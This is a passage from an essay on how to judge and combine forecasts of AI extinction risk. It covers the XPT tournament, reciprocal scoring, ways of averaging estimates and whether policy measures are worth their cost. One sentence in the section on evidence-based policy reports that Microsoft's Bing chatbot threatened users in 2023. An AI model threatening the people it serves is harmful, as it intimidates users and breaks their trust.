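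So roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. That is still more than anyone will answer, but nearly all of them add almost nothing to the comparison. Only about 1,000 of the events would have a true probability below 1%. About five of those would happen, while G's forecasts imply that ten should. The result depends on detecting that difference, so a test that asked only about those 1,000 events would work about as well.

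The original version does describe how people usually compare public figures, who choose their own subjects and rarely answer the same questions. It is a good argument against ranking two commentators on rare risks by their average scores.

### Three hundred unlikely events

G's error is also mild. Where she is wrong, the true probability averages 0.5%, so overall she expects only twice as many of these events as she should. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about people who overestimate rare risks by orders of magnitude, for example by giving 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance, but such people are much easier to catch.

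Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events. If she is right, the chance that none of them happens is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

If the true chance of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and the forecaster's probabilities will then look wrong at the usual 5% level. A rival who had given each event a one-in-a-million chance would lead her by about 3 points on the log score, because the rival's forecasts made it 20 times as probable that none would happen.

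The same calculation shows how many independent events would have to fail to happen before other estimates looked too high.

| Estimate | Who gave it for AI | Events needed, if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The concerned group, after eight weeks of debate | 14 |
| 3% | AI experts in the XPT | 99 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the XPT | 787 |
| 0.12% | The sceptics, after eight weeks of debate | About 2,500 |

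Systematic overestimation of rare risks can be detected, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that it is "simply empirically undetectable", but only if the rare events are scored on their own. If 300 ordinary questions are scored with them, an advantage of just 0.01 points on each ordinary question would offset the 3 points lost by overestimating the rare risks and hide the error.

Meteorologists can run this kind of test because extreme weather keeps recurring, with new cases of heavy rain every year. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for checking whether forecasts are reliable for extreme outcomes and applies them to rainfall in Europe.

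For AI extinction, the second row of the table would require 99 civilisations that each develop AI, and an outside observer to record what happens to them. Questions about smaller AI disasters are the obvious substitute, but their outcomes would be correlated because the disasters share causes such as the pace of progress and the quality of safeguards. Questions with correlation r never provide more information than 1/r independent ones, however many there are, so matching 300 independent questions would require a correlation below 1/300.

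A test could instead use 300 unlikely events from unrelated fields, such as coups, volcanic eruptions and bank failures. This is feasible and worth doing, because it would expose people who never go below 1% on anything. However, passing would show only that a forecaster can judge events like these. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who then announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because elections are too unlike alien landings. The main obstacle is therefore the lack of similar cases, rather than the mathematics of scoring.

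Superforecasters haven't taken such a test either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, say that no one had tested whether the methods that produced superforecasters also work for extreme risks. They expect the benefit to fall towards zero as events get rarer, but they don't know how quickly. This concession is notable because their paper is a reply to critics who had called the superforecasting programme a masquerade.

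Rough figures in the paper suggest why rarity is such a problem. A superforecaster who raises the alarm for half of the events that happen also raises it for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecaster's alarms are correct, against 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only one event in 1,000 happens, those shares fall to 0.3% and 0.16%, even on the probably too optimistic assumption that both forecasters stay as accurate. The superforecaster's alarms are still correct about twice as often, but nearly all of both forecasters' alarms are false.

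Ezra Karger, who helped run the XPT, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

### Does scoring push estimates up?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen loses almost nothing. They infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range.

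A proper score rewards reporting the average of the range, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The middle value is 0.01%, but the average is 0.34%, because the largest value dominates. Reporting 0.34% isn't biased, even though it looks high at 34 times the middle value. If the forecaster faced many risks like this one and was right about the range, about 0.34% of them would occur.

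Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule favours the average and suggest the median may better match what we mean by a person's "true belief". The median is reasonable for describing what people believe, but it would be a poor way to judge how often disasters happen.

High estimates may more often come from misplaced modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to go below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. If he answered 300 questions, this mistake would show up many times, but nobody will detect it if he only ever forecasts AI extinction.

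### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had worked on the XPT, replied that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class. People make claims about the future anyway, using words such as "negligible" that readers understand very differently. They can compare a number with other numbers and revise it when there is news.

Hickman illustrates this with two people who disagree about extinction from AI. One puts the probability at one in a million and the other at 10%, but both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The other person thinks it has an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%.

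The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. This supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "negligible". But the benefit is limited, because the sceptic could fix the inconsistency by raising the starting estimate or lowering either of the other two figures, and arithmetic can't show which correction is closer to the truth.

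Hickman's best real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on it in December 2021, and the forecast stood at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, articles in Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera said an invasion was unlikely or wouldn't happen. The forecasts were more useful than the articles, but this question resolved within three months, and forecasters could watch Russia's troops gathering. A rise in an extinction estimate from 5% to 10% might also reflect real evidence, or just a change of mood, and there will be no outcome to show which.

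Hickman also argues that short-run questions about AI can show whose worldview predicts well. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, readers have less reason to trust that person's opinion that AI is all hype. This is a sound argument about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of it, since they think success in predicting past AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones. The argument also applies to a risk estimate that is low only because the forecaster expects slow progress. But it doesn't help readers choose between people who agree on the pace of progress and disagree about what advanced AI will do.

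### Choosing questions that bear on extinction

Better short-run questions might reduce this problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose building trees in which each question bears on the next, such as whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, whether the world economy then grows by more than 15% a year, and whether AI later causes a catastrophe. They rate a possible question by its *evidence ratio*:

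evidence ratio = (difference between the average risk estimate if the answer is yes and if it is no) ÷ (typical disagreement among forecasters about each).

A good question has a high ratio because it changes people's estimates a lot and brings them closer together. Their example of a bad question is whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, since the answer would change nobody's mind about AI.

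If forecasters found a question with a high ratio, its answer could narrow the dispute years before 2100. But the ratio measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. If everyone wrongly believed that AI catastrophe depended on some benchmark, that benchmark would have a high ratio and its result would mislead them. People also misjudge how they will react, as the biosecurity forecasters did when AI passed the virology test. The search for such questions has gone badly so far. In the eight-week project with people who disagreed, the best crux would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

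### Nobody can score a "yes"

Nobody will be left to reward a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction, so scoring is unfair as well as slow. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. But if forecasts are scored only when extinction doesn't happen, the penalty for reporting a probability p is always p², and forecasters get the best score by reporting 0%, whatever they believe.

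*The extinction tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the XPT, mentions readers' suspicion that the superforecasters gave lower estimates because they are used to winning money and praise for accuracy, and nobody could collect either after extinction. This might affect people less than the formula implies, because few expect to collect a prize in 2100 anyway. Most of the tournament's prize money also rewarded other things, including forecasts of smaller disasters that might lead to extinction.

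Waiting until 2100 would settle very little, even if the scoring were fair. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and the AI experts' 3% implies 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. For the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, the factor would be 1.25. If humanity survived, someone who had thought the sceptics and the concerned group equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics a 56% chance of being right.

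People's responses to the risk make survival even harder to interpret. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can sensibly ask how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody acted, but we can't ask the same about AI, because it exists only through human action and companies already try to make it controllable. If a 20% estimate frightened governments into precautions that worked, the world would survive and the estimate would look too high. Survival to 2100 could therefore mean that the danger was always small or that the warnings helped.

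### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its questions about dates after 2030, scores each forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide people with good records into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Everyone can then have a score within days, even for a question about the next century.

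This might not produce honest forecasts. The paper imagines Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next 100 years. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious work 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win and none of them gains by changing their answer, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

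Two assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one person, here Anna, will always do the work, and everyone must expect that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Then the only way to match Anna is to work too. Neither assumption has to be exactly true for the method to help, but the second is far from true for AI. After months of work, the middle half of the XPT's AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%.

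The method also doesn't protect against mistakes that everyone shares. In the paper's mathematical model, each person who studies a question gets a signal equal to the truth, θ, plus random error. Harder work makes the error smaller, and each person's best forecast is their own signal. Suppose everyone has read the same misleading arguments, so that all the signals centre on θ + b. A person's own signal is still the best guide to what the others will say, the payments are unchanged, and harder work moves everyone's forecasts closer to θ + b instead of the truth. Karger and colleagues accept in their later paper that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee truth and may reflect shared misconceptions.

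The 2021 paper considers four other ways in which forecasters might depart from their honest beliefs, and suggests remedies:

- They may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. The organisers should use people known for accuracy.
- They may ignore information that the other team lacks. Large teams help, because if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.
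- They may be lazy, so teams should require visible contributions to discussions.
- They may collude with a friend on the other team, which anonymity makes harder.

The method did well in an experiment with ordinary questions. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten figures for 30 June, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to be offered prizes for forecasting close to the outcome, prizes for forecasting close to a panel of superforecasters' predictions, or prizes drawn by lot.

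| What the prizes rewarded | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (drawn by lot) | −0.34 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. On this measure, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against reality, and both were clearly better than a lottery. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges instead of their central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against reality (−0.51 against −0.61).

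This success depended on conditions that don't hold for extinction questions. Anyone could look up the latest oil price or Covid count, so the best way to guess what a superforecaster would say was to work out the answer. For AI extinction, the best way may be to learn what superforecasters usually think. Karger and colleagues warned in their 2022 paper that the method's logic fails if people can take that shortcut.

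The XPT made the shortcut easier. Participants predicted other people's answers separately from giving their own forecasts, so they could predict others perfectly whatever their own forecasts were. They also knew which group they were predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute's overview compares the fifth of participants who predicted others best with everyone else.

| Median for AI extinction by 2100 | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
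|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

A reader who trusted reciprocal scores would cut the experts' estimate by more than 90%. But the best fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since both groups predicted the experts equally well. The institute suggests that this is because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. If so, their higher scores are not evidence that they know more about AI.

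Reciprocal scoring could become less informative with each use. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, anyone can now look up the XPT's medians. A participant in a second tournament could start from those numbers, adjust them slightly for recent news and expect a good score, because everyone else has the same reason to do so. The estimates might then converge even if no one had learned more about whether AI could cause extinction.

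## Do the errors justify ignoring the numbers, or holding them more loosely?

If no record can show whose estimate of extinction risk from AI is accurate, one response is to ignore all the estimates. The argument is that nobody has shown skill at estimating this risk, so the published estimates carry no weight as evidence, and governments should therefore act as if the risk were negligible.

Nobody has shown this skill, and the lack of similar cases makes it hard to see how anyone could. But an estimate without a record can still carry some weight if there are good reasons behind it. Even if the estimates carried none, it wouldn't follow that the risk is negligible, because that is also an estimate without a record, and a lower one than most of the others. Someone who rejects the concerned group's 20% for lacking a record has to reject the sceptics' 0.12% too, and then has no estimate.

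"Negligible" is also vague, since it could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Tetlock made a similar complaint at a conference in June 2026, saying that experts use "a distinct possibility" when they could mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A passage in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests what they would consider low. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which puts their limit near 0.015%, an eighth of the sceptics' figure. They don't offer this limit as a forecast, but nobody could defend it with a track record.

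### How little trust would be enough?

Distrusting a high estimate reduces the risk less than one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 95% chance that the sceptics' 0.12% is right and a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right. The reader's own estimate should then be

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%,

which is nine times the sceptics' figure. To get down to 0.2%, the reader would have to give the concerned group only about a 1 in 250 chance of being right.

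Some claims deserve that little trust, or less. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, to use their own example, even a 1% chance that they were right would imply a 0.8% chance of a landing, which is far too high. But we would distrust them mainly because they had given no reason to expect aliens. People who worry about AI give reasons, such as break-ins by AI agents and what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A reader may find these reasons weak, but has to examine them, and not just the missing track record, before deciding how much to trust the estimate.

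### Who has to justify the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is better than the three steps above because it doesn't require the risk to be low. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't claim that the risk is zero or that governments should do nothing. But a government that restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, owes an explanation to the people who would have used them, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% doesn't provide one. Companies and other private decision-makers can use such forecasts if they like.

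This is also why they discuss only reasons the estimates might be too high. In a footnote, they say people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions, so the burden of evidence falls on those estimates. If anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those would need the same scrutiny.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that a measure needs more justification if it addresses anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Their example is encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because it would help criminals. The government later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge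 that society has sometimes accepted more government power in response to a new technology, as it did when terrorists began using dynamite.

This is a reasonable rule about coercion, but it considers only one way of imposing something on people. Someone who thinks a new AI system might kill her hasn't agreed to its release, just as the users of open models haven't agreed to a ban. If her neighbour stored explosives in his house, she could demand that he justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that anyone can demonstrate the danger of explosives, while the danger from AI is speculative. That is a fair distinction, but it means the dispute is about how much evidence to require as well as who has to provide it.

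They also make an unproven claim, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their 2024 essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They later gave reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, including that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society relying on a single line of defence. These reasons are plausible, but this is the same sort of judgement that they reject from forecasters. Their argument about justification needs only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that restrictions would help.

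Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that requiring strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies know the most about their systems' failures and have little reason to publish what they know, so a government that waits for proof before it requires them to report failures may wait a long time. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

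Casper and colleagues also warn that a technology can seem safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on its tenth. The simple rule for events that have never happened would have given a 1 in 11 chance of failure on that flight, so nine successes weren't good evidence that the shuttle was safe. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because calls for more research can be sincere and correct.

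The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mostly want rules that produce information, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support what they call "evidence-seeking policies". Requiring a company to report its failures restricts it much less than barring it from releasing its product, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a reporting requirement.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating harm?

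Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so it is tempting to raise every risk estimate to compensate. But a risk estimate has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance of sufficiently capable AI × chance of catastrophe given such AI.

The errors about benchmarks and mathematics concern capability, which affects only the first part of the estimate. For 2100, the sceptics and the concerned group both already put that part at about 90%. Raising it to 100% would increase the sceptics' overall estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

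Faster progress could matter more than this suggests, because it leaves less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. In the XPT's follow-up survey, participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Judging by their answers, correcting for forecasts of AI progress that were too slow might multiply a risk estimate by roughly three or four, but the superforecasters and the experts would still be far apart.

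Past errors are even less useful for judging the second part. Forecasters predicted that AI would match expert virologists years later than it did, but they then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Two errors in opposite directions don't justify raising or lowering everyone's estimate of the harm.

### Who chooses to give an estimate

The people who publish estimates may be unusually worried. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this makes it easy to believe the change might be for the worse. They think the effect is strongest among AI safety researchers, some of whom cite a high estimate to show their commitment. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

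A made-up example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose one in ten qualified people would put the risk at 20% after thinking about it, and the rest would say 0.1%. Their average is about 2.1%. If the worried people are nine times as likely to enter the field, they will make up half of it, and its average will be about 10%. Selection would make the estimate almost five times too high, but correcting for it would still leave an estimate of about 2.1%.

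Selection seems to have affected some real groups, such as the respondents to AI Digest's survey, who were mostly worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Such a group can forecast benchmarks well and still tell us little about how worried a typical expert is.

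But the field would also contain many worried people if the arguments for AI risk were sound, because people who studied them would tend to become worried and take up the subject. A fairer test would be to choose qualified people at random, pay them to study the arguments and see what they conclude. The XPT's superforecasters come a little closer to this than most groups, because they qualified through their accuracy on other subjects and few of them had ties to effective altruism.

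But that doesn't make the superforecasters' estimate more accurate. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relied on these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that experts were worse at forecasting. The XPT's results have since weakened that reason.

Other pressures could make estimates too low. Casper and colleagues point out that much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, and that most computer science academics have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and that they avoid frightening information, two biases that could also lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor can leave such pressures out when they ask whether a government has justified a restriction. Someone who wants the most accurate estimate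 has to consider pressures in both directions, and nobody has measured which are stronger.

### How much wider should a range be?

Readers can also keep a forecast but trust it less. If the forecast is a range, they can estimate roughly how much less from how often past ranges contained the outcome. On the question about AI companies' revenue, only 57.7% of the AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges contained it. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 57.7% of outcomes fall within 0.80 standard deviations of the middle and 80% fall within 1.28. The ranges therefore needed to be 1.28 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.6 times, as wide.

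The same calculation gives very different answers for other forecasts.

| Forecasts | Stated confidence | Coverage | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, revenue | 80% | 57.7% | 1.6 times |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 87.0% | 0.85 times |
| AI Digest, all seven questions | 80% | About 77% | 1.07 times |
| British experts, UK Covid deaths | 75% | 36% | 2.5 times |

The revenue figure comes from 111 ranges but only one outcome, so the figure for all seven questions is a better guide to this group. Someone forecasting AI revenue might reasonably widen their ranges by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, and by more if they have no track record.

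Revenue can't fall below zero and tends to grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to widen the range in ratios. Suppose a respondent had forecast $16 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $25.6 billion, a factor of 1.6 either way. Making this range 1.6 times as wide raises the factor to 1.6 to the power of 1.6, or about 2.1. The new range runs from about $7.5 billion to $34 billion, which contains the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

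Here, though, raising the range would be a better correction than widening it. The median forecast was about half the outcome, so most of the ranges that missed were presumably too low. A respondent who started from up-to-date revenue figures could have moved the whole range up without adding low values that nobody had reason to expect.

A risk estimate such as 3% has no track record to show how far off it might be, and holding it loosely can raise it. A reader who treats 0.3%, 3% and 30% as equally likely to be right ends up with an average of 11.1%, most of which comes from the 30%. To get a figure below 3%, the reader needs a reason, beyond being unsure, to think that 0.3% is much more likely to be right than 30%.

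Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps, like Carlsmith's, need an especially wide range. titotal notes that independent errors in the steps combine into a distribution that can span several orders of magnitude. If each of four steps is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.3. If all four are off in the same direction, because the forecaster is generally too worried or too calm, the factor is about five.

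### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Readers who don't know whom to believe often combine the estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%. The main alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%, about a sixth as much. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 0.25 and 0.0012, then takes the square root of their product (0.0173) and converts that back to a probability.

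The gap remains when a reader trusts one group more than the other.

| Weight on the concerned group | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average. If one expert is right and you don't know which, the average is the correct answer, as in the earlier example of a reader who gave the concerned group a 5% chance of being right. The geometric mean of the odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. You can scale the figures up to total 100%, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

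The geometric mean has a better record on ordinary questions. A commenter on the same post says that it and the median consistently beat the simple average on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. The simple average also barely changes with how low the low estimates are. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, it would have fallen only from 10.1% to 10.0%. Another commenter imagines nine people who correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who says 1 in 10. Their simple average is about 1%, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

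But the geometric mean can be far too sensitive to low estimates. If the 0.12% were one in a billion instead, the mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.0016%. At least one of the XPT's superforecasters gave extinction by 2030 a probability of exactly zero, and a single zero makes a group's geometric mean zero.

For the dispute about AI, I think the simple average is easier to defend, because the two groups seem to start from different views of the world, and one of those views is more likely to be roughly right than the truth is to lie between them. But equal weights have no special justification, because the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement. The number of people who share a view is also a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess of 5% can spread through a community until it looks like a consensus. When that happens, a hundred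 people repeating the guess should count for little more than one.

### Decisions that don't depend on the number

A reader who can't choose between 0.12%, 1.7%, 10.1% and 20% can still ask which decisions depend on the choice. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows one way to do this without counting future generations. US policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that a 1% risk spread over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. At the sceptics' 0.12%, removing the whole risk would still be worth $12,000 per person.

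In a draft of the same paper, Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. The comparison shows what people will pay when they believe in a danger, but in 2020 they could see others dying of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much larger figure, finding that a 1% risk would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, but its model assumes that the money buys complete safety and secures a future of extraordinary wealth. The paper also treats 1% as the bottom of the range among AI experts, although at least a quarter of the XPT's AI experts gave a lower figure.

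Real measures remove only part of a risk. If a measure costs c dollars per person and removes a share f of the risk, it is worth its cost when the risk is above

c ÷ (f × $10,000,000).

The table applies this formula to four measures, using invented figures. The last measure brings a benefit but increases the risk, so for that one the formula gives the level the risk has to stay below.

| Measure | Cost or benefit per person | Effect on the risk | Worth doing if the risk is |
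|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and government expertise | Costs $10 | Cuts it by 1% | Above 0.01% |
| A very large safety research programme | Costs $1,000 | Cuts it by 5% | Above 0.2% |
| A long halt to advanced AI development | Costs $200,000 | Cuts it by 40% | Above 5% |
| Encouraging open releases of powerful models | Brings $2,000 | Raises it by 5% | Below 0.4% |

The audits are worth their cost at all four estimates, so the sceptics and the concerned group can support them without agreeing on the risk. Even if the audits cut the risk by only a tenth of 1%, they would still barely be worth their cost at 0.12%. The research programme is worth its cost at every estimate except 0.12%. The halt is worth its cost at 10.1% but not at 1.7%, so the decision would depend on how one averages two numbers that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that accepting even a 1% risk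 would push governments towards drastic measures such as a halt. On these figures, a 1% risk wouldn't push them to a halt, because it costs too much.

Acting as if the risk were negligible is not a neutral choice, as the case of open releases shows. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends cautiously encouraging them because they spread power and help defenders, but it acknowledges that they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. On the table's figures, open releases are worthwhile only if the sceptics are right.

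People on both sides have agreed on specific measures. In November 2025, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They all supported independent audits, whistleblower protections, technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own. *AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, took a similar approach and found twenty policies that perform well in each of five scenarios for AI.

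Some of these measures would be worth having even if AI could never cause extinction. Better cyber defences also protect hospitals from human criminals, and screening orders for genetic material helps against any would-be bioterrorist. If a measure brings other benefits of b dollars per person, c in the formula becomes c − b. If b exceeds c, the measure is worthwhile even if the risk is zero. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, judges disaster policy by the harm it avoids, so 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 counts as success. By that standard, many of these measures could be worthwhile in smaller disasters.

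Choosing only measures that everyone accepts means forgoing a larger benefit if the risk is high. At a 20% risk, the halt in the table would bring a net benefit of $600,000 per person, compared with about $20,000 for the audits. (Both amounts are probably too high, because the $10 million figure comes from people's willingness to pay to avoid small risks.) According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting slowly may expose people to harm, while acting without understanding may produce bad policy. Governments can reduce the harm from waiting by preparing stricter measures in advance, for example by working out how they would verify a halt before deciding whether to have one.

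Better evidence about how well the measures work might also help more than another estimate of the risk. If the halt removed 80% of the risk instead of 40%, it would be justified at any risk above 2.5%. If it removed only 4%, because some countries ignored it, the risk would have to be above 50%. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make the danger worse, no estimate, however high, would justify the halt.
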